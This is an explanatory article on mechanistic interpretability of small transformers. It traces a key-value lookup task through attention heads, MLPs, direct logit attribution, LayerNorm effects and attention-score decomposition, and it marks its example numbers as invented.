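# Tracing a behaviour through attention heads, MLP blocks and neuron groups in small transformers

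## What is a route through a small transformer?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. It computes these scores using many simple units whose weights nobody wrote by hand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those units do, roughly as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled binary. One thing they look for is a route, which is a chain of units that carries information from particular input tokens to the output, together with a description of how each unit feeds the next.

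A toy task makes this concrete. Alex (2026), in *From Retrieval Motifs To SGD Circuit Selection*, trains a small transformer on streams of symbols in which "W K V" writes value V to key K and "R K V" reads back the latest value of K. Take the start of such a stream:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | W | K00 | V12 | W | K03 | V04 | R | K00 |

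The next token should be V12, which the model predicts from position 8, the prediction position. Position 3 is the support position because it holds the value needed for the answer. Position 6 is a distractor because it holds a value for the wrong key. The project's *Analysis CLI Guide* labels these roles "prediction", "support_value" and "value_distractors". The roles depend on the read. If the stream later writes V07 to K00, then at the next read of K00 the support position is the position of that V07, and position 3 is a distractor holding a stale value.

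Alex's drafts are the work of one person, without peer review, and Alex presents them as a running record and not as final claims.

### The residual stream and the answer margin

The model first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, which in Alex's model has 128 entries. From then on every position has its own running vector, the residual stream. The components of the model are attention heads and MLP blocks (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small network of neurons). Each component takes a linear projection of the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. So the final vector at position $i$ is a plain sum:

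$$x_i = \text{embedding}_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} h(x)_i + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m(x)_i$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the stream a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. Whatever a component adds stays there until another component adds its negative. They saw hints that some neurons cancel contributions this way, since their input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. Components can also use separate subspaces of the stream, so that they don't affect one another. A later component receives only the total. The analyst splits that total into contributions, and the split is exact because projections are linear.

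At the end, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into one number per vocabulary token, the logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For the question "how strongly does the model favour the right answer $y$?", Alex uses the answer margin

$$m = \text{logit}_y - \log \sum_{z \neq y} e^{\text{logit}_z}$$

which is the log-odds of the correct token: zero when the model gives it a probability of one half, about 2.2 at 90%. Other work subtracts the logit of a single stated competitor instead, say V12 minus V04. The two versions can disagree, because the second ignores any third token that happens to rise. As the final vector is a sum, one can also ask what each component adds directly to a logit (direct logit attribution), leaving aside everything it does by way of later components.

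LayerNorm makes it harder to separate the components' contributions to the stream. Before a component reads the stream, and again before the unembedding, most transformers subtract the vector's mean, divide by its standard deviation and rescale the entries with learned weights. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so each contribution depends a little on all the others. Elhage and colleagues ignore LayerNorm in their toy models, on the grounds that it folds into the neighbouring weights up to a variable scale. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, keep it. They centre each contribution separately and divide it by the standard deviation of the full stream, so that the parts still add up. This works for the run being analysed, but it doesn't show what would happen if a component were removed, since the removal would also change the divisor.

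### A head as two matrices

Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. Textbooks describe them with queries, keys and values, three vectors that the head computes at every position. Elhage and colleagues regroup the same arithmetic:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

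The QK matrix, $W_Q^\top W_K$, combines the vectors at positions $i$ and $j$ into a number that determines how strongly $i$ attends to $j$. The OV matrix, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head adds at $i$ for each unit of attention on $j$. In the toy task, a useful head at position 8 needs a QK matrix that scores position 3 above position 6 and an OV matrix that raises the V12 logit when V12 is at the attended position. A head can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other.

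Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating the two matrices separately. Suppose we run an attention-only model once, record where every head attends, and then run it again with those attention patterns frozen. Ignoring LayerNorm, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so the only non-linear part of the original model is computing where each head attends.

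The separation can make a head favour wrong phrases. In one of their examples, a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It must then also raise the probability of "keep … in bay", because the QK factor depends on "keep" and "in", the OV factor depends on "keep" and "bay", and nothing in the head depends on all three words.

### MLP neurons

An MLP block works on one position at a time. It is a sum over neurons:

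$$m(x) = \sum_n \phi(w^{\text{in}}_n \cdot x)\, w^{\text{out}}_n$$

Each neuron compares the stream with its input direction and adds its output direction to the stream in proportion to its activation. The function $\phi$ (usually ReLU or GELU) passes large positive values and mostly blocks negative ones. Chen and colleagues build on an older observation by Geva and colleagues that this has the same form as attention, with the input directions acting as keys and the output directions as values. An attention head searches over the positions in the sequence, while an MLP searches over its own fixed list of neurons.

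The input to $\phi$ is an exact sum of contributions from earlier components, but the output can't be split this way, because two contributions can each leave a neuron inactive on their own and activate it together. The step from the last MLP's activations to the logits is linear again. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless left MLPs out of most of their analysis because they had made much less progress on them, and they called this omission a major weakness.

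### Three ways for one head to read another

Substituting the sum for the residual stream into the formula for a head puts the earlier components in three places. Elhage and colleagues named each case.

In Q-composition, an earlier component's output at the attending position changes the later head's query, and so changes what the head matches against. In K-composition, the earlier component's output at the attended position changes that position's key, so the position draws more or less attention. In V-composition, the earlier component's output changes the value, which is the content the later head moves. An earlier component can also feed a later MLP through the input directions of the MLP's neurons.

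Unlike Q- and K-composition, V-composition makes two heads act as a single "virtual" head, because the second head moves what the first has already moved. If the heads have attention patterns $A^{h_1}$ and $A^{h_2}$, the virtual head has the pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and the OV matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. Q- and K-composition act through the softmax and give no such product. They change how much weight the second head gives to other content.

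How much two heads can compose shows in the weights alone. For K-composition, Elhage and colleagues compute

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

(the norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries) and subtract what random matrices of the same shape would give. In their two-layer model, the link that stood out was K-composition between a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and several second-layer heads. They called these second-layer heads induction heads. Given "… A B … A", induction heads attend to B and predict it. A bug in their library made the first published diagram of these links too sparse. The corrected diagram still has the previous-token link, and it shows that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The ratio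 measures what the second head could pick up from the first, not whether it does so on a given input.

### A two-step solution, as a hypothesis

Induction heads suggest how a model might solve the key-value task. The obstacle is that keys and values are at different positions. Information only flows forward, and position 2 comes before V12, so nothing at position 2 can depend on V12 in any layer. A head at position 8 could fetch the value most directly by attending to position 3. But in the first layer, the vector at position 3 contains only V12 and perhaps some information about position, with nothing about K00. The vector at position 6 likewise contains V04 with nothing about its key. A first-layer head therefore cannot identify which value belongs to the queried key.

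Two heads in different layers can manage it. The lower head attends, from each value position, to the token just before it, and copies the key across: position 3 now carries K00 as well as V12, and position 6 carries K03 as well as V04. The upper head, at position 8, has K00 in its query. Its QK matrix gives matching keys a high score, so it attends to position 3, and its OV matrix copies V12 to position 8, where the unembedding picks it up. Written as chains:

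- K00 at position 2 → value input of the lower head → key input of the upper head → output
- K00 at position 8 → query input of the upper head → output
- V12 at position 3 → value input of the upper head → output

Only the last chain carries the identity of the answer, while the other two determine how much weight it gets. Without the first chain, the upper head still copies values, but it can no longer give V12 more weight than V04.

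This account is a hypothesis. Alex lists a version of it among those still to be tested, with an extra role for the first MLP in shaping how the model represents keys and values. It is also incomplete, because after an overwrite two value positions carry the tag K00, and matching on the tag alone gives them equal scores. Something else has to favour the later write, perhaps a bias towards recent positions in the upper head or an earlier component that marks stale values. Reads also repeat the pairing of key and value. "R K00 V12" puts V12 right after K00 a second time, so if K00 comes up again before another write changes its value, the model can take the answer from the earlier read or the original write.

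The best support from outside the project comes from a similar task. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer model with one head per layer to add numbers modulo 59, some of which may be given as variables, as in "b=17, b+19". In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable name just before it. In the second, the final equals sign attends to the numbers whose names match the ones in the sum, and the QK score between two names peaks only when they are the same. In Alex's task the queried key already stands at the prediction position, but here the equals sign is not a variable name, so the first head must also fetch the names in the sum. The second head therefore depends on the first through both its query and its key. Exoo and colleagues analysed a single training run of a model without normalisation, biases or a first-layer MLP, and none of the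 example sequences they show reassigns a variable, so the latest-write problem doesn't arise.

*Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers*, an earlier study from Alex's project, followed six training runs of a two-layer model on a simpler lookup task without overwrites. In all six runs, the model solved the task almost perfectly and ended with a second-layer head doing the retrieval, though which head did so varied between runs. A probe (a test of whether one can read a given variable off the activations) did not reach its threshold for "which slot matches" in any run, but a stricter score for whether the model causally uses that variable reached its threshold in four. These results are a reason for caution, because the model may well perform the matching step without relying on a single head for it.

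### Routes, circuits and other uses of the word

A route is a chain of components from the input tokens to the output, with each step labelled by the input (query, key, value or MLP) that the earlier component feeds. A list of important components leaves out these labels. For example, if switching off either of two heads ruins the answer, both heads belong on the list, whether the lower head feeds the upper head's key (as above), query or value, or the two don't interact and each adds half of the margin.

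A circuit is a set of routes that together produce a behaviour, such as the three chains above. The standard example is a circuit of 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. It completes "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". Some heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. When Chen and colleagues tested their tracing method on this circuit, they checked that it recovered the three known links between groups of heads and identified whether each link ran through the query, the key or the value.

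Routes in this sense are unrelated to routing in mixture-of-experts models, where a learned gate sends each token to a few of many parallel MLPs. In the models discussed here, every component runs on every token.

Elhage and colleagues write of end-to-end paths, and Chen and colleagues use "path" and "computational route" for much the same thing. "Information flow route", a term from Ferrando and Voita (2024), is a near-synonym, but as Chen and colleagues point out, the method of that name follows only the value input and gives unsigned scores, which don't distinguish a component that suppresses the answer from one that promotes it. In Alex's software, "route" has a narrower meaning. A candidate route in the *Analysis CLI Guide* is one link of a chain, defined by one head, a few dimensions of its query input, a stage of the model and a position role. An example is four query dimensions of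 head L2H1, measured at the queried key. Layers and heads count from zero, so L2H1 is the second head of the third layer.

### The reference model, and why it is small

Alex's reference model has 3 layers with 4 heads each, a residual stream 128 wide, 512 neurons per MLP and 626,048 parameters in total. It learns by next-token prediction on 8,000 streams with 8 possible keys and 128 possible values. Each training stream uses two or three of the keys and contains eight overwrites and six or seven reads. Only about 13% of the tokens to predict are answers, and many of the rest are newly written values that no model could predict, so Alex reports accuracy on the answers alone.

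That accuracy is about 96% on new streams of the kind used in training. It is 87% on key-value pairs that Alex kept out of training, and 51% on longer structures with four or five keys and ten to twelve overwrites. Simple shortcuts do not explain these figures. Returning either the last value before the read or the first value ever written to the key scores zero, and returning the most frequent value scores at most about 15%. The first-value rule would get the eight-token example right, so that example is easier than the reads on which Alex grades the model. The 87% is probably slightly too high, because Alex chose this checkpoint (the weights saved at step 13,000) by its score on those same held-out pairs. A route traced in this model therefore explains a lookup that works well on short streams but fails about half the time on longer ones.

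The accuracies and the training histories come from two different runs with the same seed, size and optimiser settings. The project's *Reproducibility* page warns against mixing their numbers. For the second run, Alex saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, then replayed the first 6,000 steps and saved one at every step. With a large model, storage alone would make this difficult. A small model also allows exhaustive tests, because twelve heads have 4,096 subsets and a researcher can switch off each subset in turn.

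A small model may not resemble a large one, though some findings carry over. Elhage and colleagues found many induction heads in large models too, again built on K-composition with a previous-token head. But a large model's heads need not do the exact matching that the toy task rewards. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, describe "fuzzy" induction heads that match words across languages, match antonyms, or match "aunt" with "uncle". *Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers* disclaims any conclusion about scale. Details also differ between models of similar size. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for circuits behind four tasks in three language models of about a billion parameters each, from separate training pipelines. The method for finding a circuit worked across all three pipelines,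 but the circuits it found differed.

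## How much does each component add directly to the answer?

The model converts the summed component outputs at the prediction position into logits using only a normalisation and one matrix multiplication, the unembedding. An analyst can therefore calculate from a single run how much each component's own output moved the answer margin, a method called direct logit attribution. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents it as an extension of the logit lens, a 2020 technique that applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. Direct logit attribution applies the same two steps to the output of one component.

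### Splitting the margin into a sum

Write $x$ for the final vector, $\bar{x}$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of its entries, $\gamma$ for LayerNorm's learned scales, and $u_y$ for the column of $W_U$ that belongs to token $y$. For a correct token $y$ and a competitor $y'$,

$$\text{logit}_y - \text{logit}_{y'} = \frac{w \cdot (x - \bar{x})}{\sigma}, \qquad w = \gamma \odot (u_y - u_{y'})$$

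where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Since $x$ is a sum of component outputs $c$, and subtracting the mean is a linear operation, the margin is also a sum:

$$\text{logit}_y - \text{logit}_{y'} = \sum_c \frac{w \cdot (c - \bar{c})}{\sigma}$$

Each term is one component's direct contribution. If LayerNorm adds a learned constant vector, the margin has one more term, which belongs to no component. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the mean subtraction, and *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the same identity for that case. A head's term can be split further by the positions it attends to, and an MLP's term by neuron.

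The equation is exact only for the current run, because removing a component would also change $\sigma$. Researchers usually treat $\sigma$ as a constant anyway, which they call freezing LayerNorm. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) states this convention explicitly.

The score uses the difference between the correct token's logit and a competitor's because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the model's prediction. The softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so adding 5 to all of them multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. A score based on the correct logit alone would credit a component that did this with 5, while a score based on the difference would give it 0. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out that the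 difference in logits also equals the difference in log-probability. A margin of 3.0 therefore means that the model gives the correct token about 20 times the probability of the competitor.

When there is no obvious competing answer, Chen and colleagues subtract the average of all the unembedding vectors, which also removes any constant shared by all the logits. Alex's margin against the log-sum-exp of all other logits is also unaffected by such constants, but it isn't linear in the logits, so it doesn't split into a sum of contributions from each component.

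### An invented example, and the choice of competitor

This example uses a two-layer model with one head and one MLP per layer, reading the eight-token stream from the first section. The numbers below are invented. V04 is the value of the other key, and V07 is a value that has not yet appeared in the stream.

| Component | V12 minus V04 | V12 minus V07 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Lower head | +0.1 | 0.0 |
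| First MLP | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Upper head | +3.1 | +2.6 |
| Second MLP | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| **Margin** | **3.0** | **3.5** |

The upper head contributes most of the margin. The second MLP reduces the margin over V04, which would be 3.9 without that MLP's output if $\sigma$ stayed the same.

V04 is the best wrong token here because the margin over it is smaller. Removing the first MLP's direct contribution, with everything else unchanged, reduces the margin over V04 from 3.0 to 2.5 and the margin over V07 from 3.5 to 2.1, so V07 becomes the best wrong token. An analyst who always subtracts the current best wrong logit sees a drop from 3.0 to 2.1. This drop of 0.9 combines the MLP's effect with the switch from V04 to V07, so it matches neither the MLP's contribution against V04 (0.5) nor its contribution against V07 (1.4). The best wrong token can also change between two prompts or two checkpoints,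 which causes the same problem.

Fixing the competitor solves this problem because both runs then use the same direction $w$. One of the tools in Alex's *Analysis CLI Guide* removes part of a residual vector and tests whether a replacement restores the answer. It reports the margin against two fixed competitors, the best wrong tokens from the clean run and the damaged run. According to the guide, a change of competitor could otherwise hide a successful repair. Using both also makes it less likely that a third token overtakes the competitor unnoticed.

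The choice of comparison token depends on the question. Suppose the stream later writes V07 to K00, replacing V12, and then reads K00. The margin of V07 over V04 tests whether the model picks the right key, while the margin of V07 over V12 tests whether it picks the latest write. A head that copies both of K00's values equally would raise the first margin but add nothing to the second.

A component can also appear to oppose the answer merely because of the competitor chosen for comparison. In Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a one-layer model without normalisation completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". Its logits are the sum of a direct path from the current input, a path through attention and a path through the MLP. The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". "E" has the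 highest total because it is the only continuation that all three paths score fairly highly. The MLP path contributes negatively when "E" is compared with "ATION", and the attention path does when "E" is compared with "ely".

### A model in which direct paths are nearly the whole story

Direct attribution is most informative when components have little opportunity to affect one another. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) studies an attention-only transformer trained on a symbolic version of the "Alice and Bob" task. Each sequence has a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker at which the model must produce the name that appeared only once. Six names give 60 possible sequences. The model has no MLPs or LayerNorm, and its residual stream has only eight dimensions.

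A model with no attention layer gives each of the six names a probability of about 17%. One layer with one head narrows the choice to the two names in the sequence and gives each about half. Two heads of half the width, with the same total number of parameters, reach 100% accuracy. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so this result shows that two heads in one layer can represent a solution, but doesn't test whether the model would handle unseen sequences.

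Neither head receives the other's output, and no normalisation couples them, so deleting one head's output changes each logit by exactly that head's direct contribution. Only the embeddings act indirectly, by determining where the heads attend and what they copy.

Adhikari projected each component's output onto four directions: the correct name, the incorrect name, their sum and their difference. The first head's output lies closest to the sum, and the second head's lies closest to the difference. In idealised form, with $c$ and $i$ as the directions of the correct and incorrect names, the model adds

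$$a(c + i) + b(c - i) = (a+b)\,c + (a-b)\,i$$

and when $a$ and $b$ are about equal, the incorrect name cancels. Adhikari calls the first head additive and the second contrastive, while noting that the second also has some output along the correct-name and sum directions.

A head's score also depends on which competitor the margin uses. An ideal additive head raises both names, so it would score near zero on a margin of correct minus incorrect, but clearly above zero on a margin against a name that is absent from the sequence. On the idealised directions, the contrastive head alone would put the correct name first, and the additive head would widen the correct name's lead over the four absent names. The division of labour between the heads also depends on positional information. When Adhikari trained the same architecture without positional embeddings, accuracy fell to about 70% and the two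 heads had similar attention patterns.

Adhikari also trained a version with two layers and one head in each, where the direct paths are no longer enough. At the repeated name, the first head's attention depends on the order of the two earlier names. The second head, at the final marker, then attends to the information the first has gathered. To test how the second head uses it, Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the second head's query, key or value input in turn. Accuracy dropped by about 100%, 27% and 93% respectively. The abstract of Adhikari's version in the 2026 workshop proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics describes the composition as primarily query-key, but accuracy fell far more when the value input was changed than when the key input was. The subtraction also seems to push the second head towards wrong answers rather than simply remove information,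 since a drop of about 100% leaves almost no correct answers, while guessing between the two names would get half of them right.

### Components that act through later ones

Direct attribution at the final marker includes only what components write at that position, where the model makes its prediction. It therefore leaves out what the two-layer model's first head writes at the repeated name.

The same goes for the lower head in the proposed key-value route, whose important output is at position 3. Its score of +0.1 in the invented table comes only from its output at position 8. If the hypothesis is right, removing this head entirely would destroy most of the margin.

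*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* uses a direct accounting that credits each part of the margin to the last component that wrote it. The language models must choose a label, and copier heads in the last six layers read label information already gathered at the prediction position and turn it into logits. In a Qwen model, 14 heads account for half of the direct swing between labels, and 46 account for 80%.

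In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) used direct attribution to find neurons that push a model towards its answer, then path patching to find the heads that feed those neurons. Their prompts have the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". In Qwen2.5-3b, a model with about three billion parameters, they projected every neuron's output onto the " Yes" unembedding vector minus the " No" one. A neuron in layer 30 had a strongly positive score (the "Yes" neuron) and one in layer 31 had a strongly negative score (the "No" neuron). These scores don't show which heads feed the neurons, but path patching measures what each head sends to them. It identified one head in layer 24 as the main source for the "Yes" neuron and another in the same layer as the main source for the "No" neuron. An earlier head, in layer 20, feeds both.

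### What freezing LayerNorm hides

Suppose a component contributes $d$ to a margin $m$, and deleting its output from the final vector changes the standard deviation from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$. Leaving learned constants aside, the new margin is

$$m' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,(m - d)$$

Frozen attribution predicts a margin of $m - d$ after a component is deleted, which leaves out the factor in front, the old standard deviation divided by the new one. A component with a direct score of $d = 0$ can therefore still make the model less confident if its output is large but perpendicular to $w$. If deleting it shrinks the standard deviation by a fifth, a margin of 3.0 rises to 3.75.

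Real models contain neurons that work like this. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) studied "confidence neurons" in GPT-2 Medium, which have large weights and a nearly uniform effect on all logits. Holding any of the top three at its average activation changed the model's loss. The researchers also made a version without LayerNorm by fine-tuning the model while replacing each LayerNorm's standard deviation with a fixed number, one LayerNorm at a time. In that version, the same intervention had no effect.

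The frozen score can also err the other way and assign a component a share of the margin when deleting it would leave the margin unchanged. This happens if the component's output points along the stream, because deleting it only shortens the vector and the normalisation restores the length. *READ* (2026) identifies this problem in a video classifier with a different architecture, where the part of the readout direction that responds only to length makes up 32–44% of the whole. Instead of using one fixed direction, *READ* averages the gradient of the normalised logit along the path from the stream before a block to the stream after it.

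Baroni and colleagues compared the frozen score of every head in GPT-2 small with the head's true direct effect, which they obtained by subtracting its output from the final stream and recomputing the normalisation. Over 1,000 text sequences, the average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). The discrepancy was zero in the version of the model without LayerNorm. They measured the raw logit of the correct token, which includes parts shared by all tokens, so the error for a margin may well be smaller.

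A correct total doesn't show that the individual terms are reliable. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the attributions add up to within 0.04 of an exact margin of 4.31. That check only covers whether the terms add up for the run as it happened, while Baroni and colleagues tested what happens when one term is missing.

### Plotting attribution against ablation

The standard check is to ablate each component, measure how far the margin falls, and plot that fall against the component's direct contribution. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) applies both measurements to every pretrained checkpoint of models trained on a controlled in-context task. In Alex's toolkit, which is one person's unreviewed work, the command "path-logit-decomposition" draws the plot.

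Components whose effect is purely direct fall on the diagonal. A component with a direct score near zero but a large ablation effect, like the lower head in the proposed route, affects the answer through later components. If a component has a large direct score but a small ablation effect, other heads may be compensating for its loss. Both axes must use the same kind of removal. For example, if the ablation replaces an output with its average over many inputs, a head that adds the same helpful vector every time will have a high direct score but no ablation effect. The analyst should therefore subtract the average's contribution from the direct score before comparing the two.

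The true direct effect, as Baroni and colleagues define it, helps explain why some points lie off the diagonal. The difference between it and the frozen score is the error due to LayerNorm, and the difference between it and the full ablation effect comes from what later components do with the output. For the last MLP, the second difference is zero because no component comes after it.

The example command in the *Analysis CLI Guide* limits ablation to the top eight components at two checkpoints. If "top" means the largest direct scores, the plot will tend to omit components that act only through others. The reference model has twelve heads and three MLP blocks, so ablating all fifteen would take little compute. The guide is a manual and doesn't present a finished decomposition. In the April 2026 draft, Alex listed splitting the margin into attention, MLP and readout paths among the things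 the project could not yet do.

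## Why does a head attend where it does?

Direct logit attribution takes the attention pattern as given. In the invented example above, the upper head contributed +3.1 to the margin by copying V12 from position 3, and it would have contributed the same amount whatever had made it attend there. The head attended to position 3 because of its attention scores, the numbers that go into the softmax. Like the logits, these scores can be split exactly into contributions from earlier components.

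### The score as a double sum

Let $s_{ij}$ be the score between an attending position $i$ and an attended position $j$, and write $W_{QK}$ for the QK matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$. If component $a$ wrote $a_i$ at position $i$ and component $b$ wrote $b_j$ at position $j$, multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_a \sum_b a_i^\top W_{QK}\, b_j$$

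Each term belongs to a pair of components, one writing to the query side (the attending position) and one to the key side (the attended position). For head L2H1 in Alex's model, eleven components can write to each side: the embedding, eight heads and two MLP blocks. That makes 121 terms for each pair of positions, plus a few for biases. The analyst freezes LayerNorm here, as in direct attribution.

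Suppose the upper head at position 8 of the eight-token stream reads from only two writers per side: the embedding and the lower head, which copies the previous token. The lower head then writes R at position 8, K00 at position 3 and K03 at position 6. The scores below are invented.

| Query-side writer | Key-side writer | Position 3 (V12) | Position 6 (V04) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (K00) | Embedding (the value) | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
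| Embedding (K00) | Lower head (the value's key) | 4.0 | 0.6 | +3.4 |
| Lower head (R) | Embedding (the value) | 1.5 | 1.6 | −0.1 |
| Lower head (R) | Lower head (the value's key) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| **Score** | | **6.0** | **2.5** | **+3.5** |

The support position scores highest because of one pair, K00 from the embedding at position 8 and K00 from the lower head at position 3. This pair also gives two labelled steps of the route, from the embedding to the upper head's query and from the lower head to its key. The term for R and the value's embedding is the second largest at position 3, but it is about as large at position 6, so it could explain why the head attends more to values than to other tokens after a read marker, but not why it attends more to V12 than to V04. If the lower head wrote nothing at the two value positions, their scores would be 1.8 and 1.7, and the upper head would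 attend to them almost equally.

Every term in the attention score is a query signal multiplied by a key signal, so a strong signal on one side has no effect without a matching signal on the other. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives an example from a language model whose weight matrices it splits into small subcomponents. One query subcomponent responds strongly to some forms of "to be", including the "be" in "can be written as". But on some of these tokens it has no causal importance, because it changes the attention pattern only if a matching key subcomponent is also active at an earlier position.

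### Only differences between positions matter

A constant added to every score cancels in the softmax, just as it does for the logits, so the ratio of two attention weights depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = e^{\,s_{ij} - s_{ik}}$$

In the example, position 3 scores 3.5 higher than position 6, so it gets about 33 times the weight. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) uses this fact to argue that the global mean of the activation vectors has little effect on how one interprets a head's scores.

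Ranking the terms of an attention score by size can mislead, because a term of 10 that is the same at every position has no effect on where the head attends. For example, a bias in the key vectors adds the same amount at every attended position, so it cancels in the softmax. A bias in the query vector multiplies each position's key, and the keys differ, so it raises the scores of some kinds of token relative to others, whatever token the head is attending from.

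For the key-value task, the useful summary is the support-minus-distractor separation. With $p$ as the prediction position, $s^*$ as the support position and $D$ as the set of distractors,

$$\text{separation} = s_{p,s^*} - \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} s_{p,d}$$

A second measure is the share of reads in which the support scores higher than every distractor. This rate can reveal failures that the average hides. Suppose the support scores 6.0 and three distractors score 2.0, 2.0 and 7.0, where the 7.0 belongs to a stale value of the same key. The separation is still +2.3, but the head puts 2.7 times as much weight on the stale value as on the right one. However, the rate does not reflect the size of the margin. A support position that scores 0.1 higher than each of nine distractors gets only 11% of the attention among those ten positions, when an even split would give it 10%. Neither measure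 covers tokens that hold no value, such as W or the start marker, and these can take most of the attention.

The command "bilinear-qk-match-separation" in the *Analysis CLI Guide* reports a mean separation and a "support_beats_all_rate" for one head at each checkpoint, along with the answer margin. It can also group the reads by queried key, which would reveal a head that handles only some of the eight keys. The guide, which comes from Alex's unreviewed one-person project, shows how to test L2H1 as a matcher but gives no measured values.

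### A QK matrix as a few pairs of directions

The double sum shows which components wrote the matching signals, but not which parts of their outputs the head uses. For that, researchers use the singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites the QK matrix as

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k (x_i \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

The vectors $u_k$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the $v_k$, and the singular values $\sigma_k$ are in descending order. Each term multiplies the amount of $u_k$ on the query side by the amount of $v_k$ on the key side. As *Talking Heads* (2024) notes, the number of non-zero singular values cannot exceed the head's dimension. Each head in Alex's model has 32 dimensions, a quarter of the stream's width, so it has at most 32 non-zero terms.

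*Talking Heads* also found a practical reason for the split. The composition ratio from the first section was not reliably higher for pairs of heads known to interact than for a head paired with a random one. When the researchers computed the ratio for single terms of the decomposition, some heads clearly stood out as matching one term of another head.

A rank-4 version of a QK route keeps only the terms with the four largest singular values, and a rank-8 version keeps eight. The *Analysis CLI Guide* uses both for L2H1. If the rank-8 scores separate support from distractors about as well as the full scores, eight pairs of directions are enough for the selection.

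A head needs seven directions to match eight keys only if each key must score equally well against itself and equally badly against the other seven. With four directions, it can place two keys at opposite ends of each axis, so that a key scores 1 against itself and 0 or −1 against the rest. With two, it could space the keys evenly around a circle. Each key would then score 1 against itself and 0.71 against its nearest neighbours, and larger weights could widen that gap. So a low-rank version of the head may still score the correct key above every distractor, even if the discarded directions contribute much of the separation.

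### Do the leading directions match what is in the stream?

Singular values depend only on the weights. If the stream never has a component along $u_1$, the first term is zero however large $\sigma_1$ is, so we need to compare the leading directions with the vectors the head actually receives.

Alex's command "contextual-svd-alignment" makes this comparison for L2H1 at the prediction position and at the support position. Its example settings use the head's top four singular directions and four principal components of the residual vectors, which are the directions along which those vectors vary most. Chance alone would produce little overlap, because a random direction in a 128-dimensional stream has on average 4/128, or about 3%, of its squared length inside a given four-dimensional subspace. A large overlap would show that the head reads directions in which the stream varies, but not that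 the variation encodes the key. To check that, the guide has a separate command that tests whether the vectors cluster by queried key.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a match. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, trained a toy model that stores 20 features (directions that each stand for one property of the input) in 10 dimensions. Without an attention head, the features formed ten pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. They then added a head that had to attend whenever one chosen feature was present on the query side and another on the key side. The trained QK matrix had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along the two chosen features. Those two features had also become perpendicular to all the others. The same thing happened with 100 features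 and 20 pairs to match.

In their theorem for a single pair, the singular vector is proportional to $\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1$ rather than to the feature $x_1$ itself. Here $\Sigma_X$ is the sum of the outer products of all features on that side. The two vectors are parallel when the features spread evenly in all directions, but point in different directions when the features overlap unevenly.

The toy model's 20 pairs had distinct singular values because their target scores fell from 26 to 7. In the key-value task, eight keys with equal roles would give nearly equal singular values, so the SVD could return mixtures of the keys' directions instead of one direction per key. The subspace could still encode the keys even if no single direction stood for K00, so the comparison should be between subspaces rather than single vectors.

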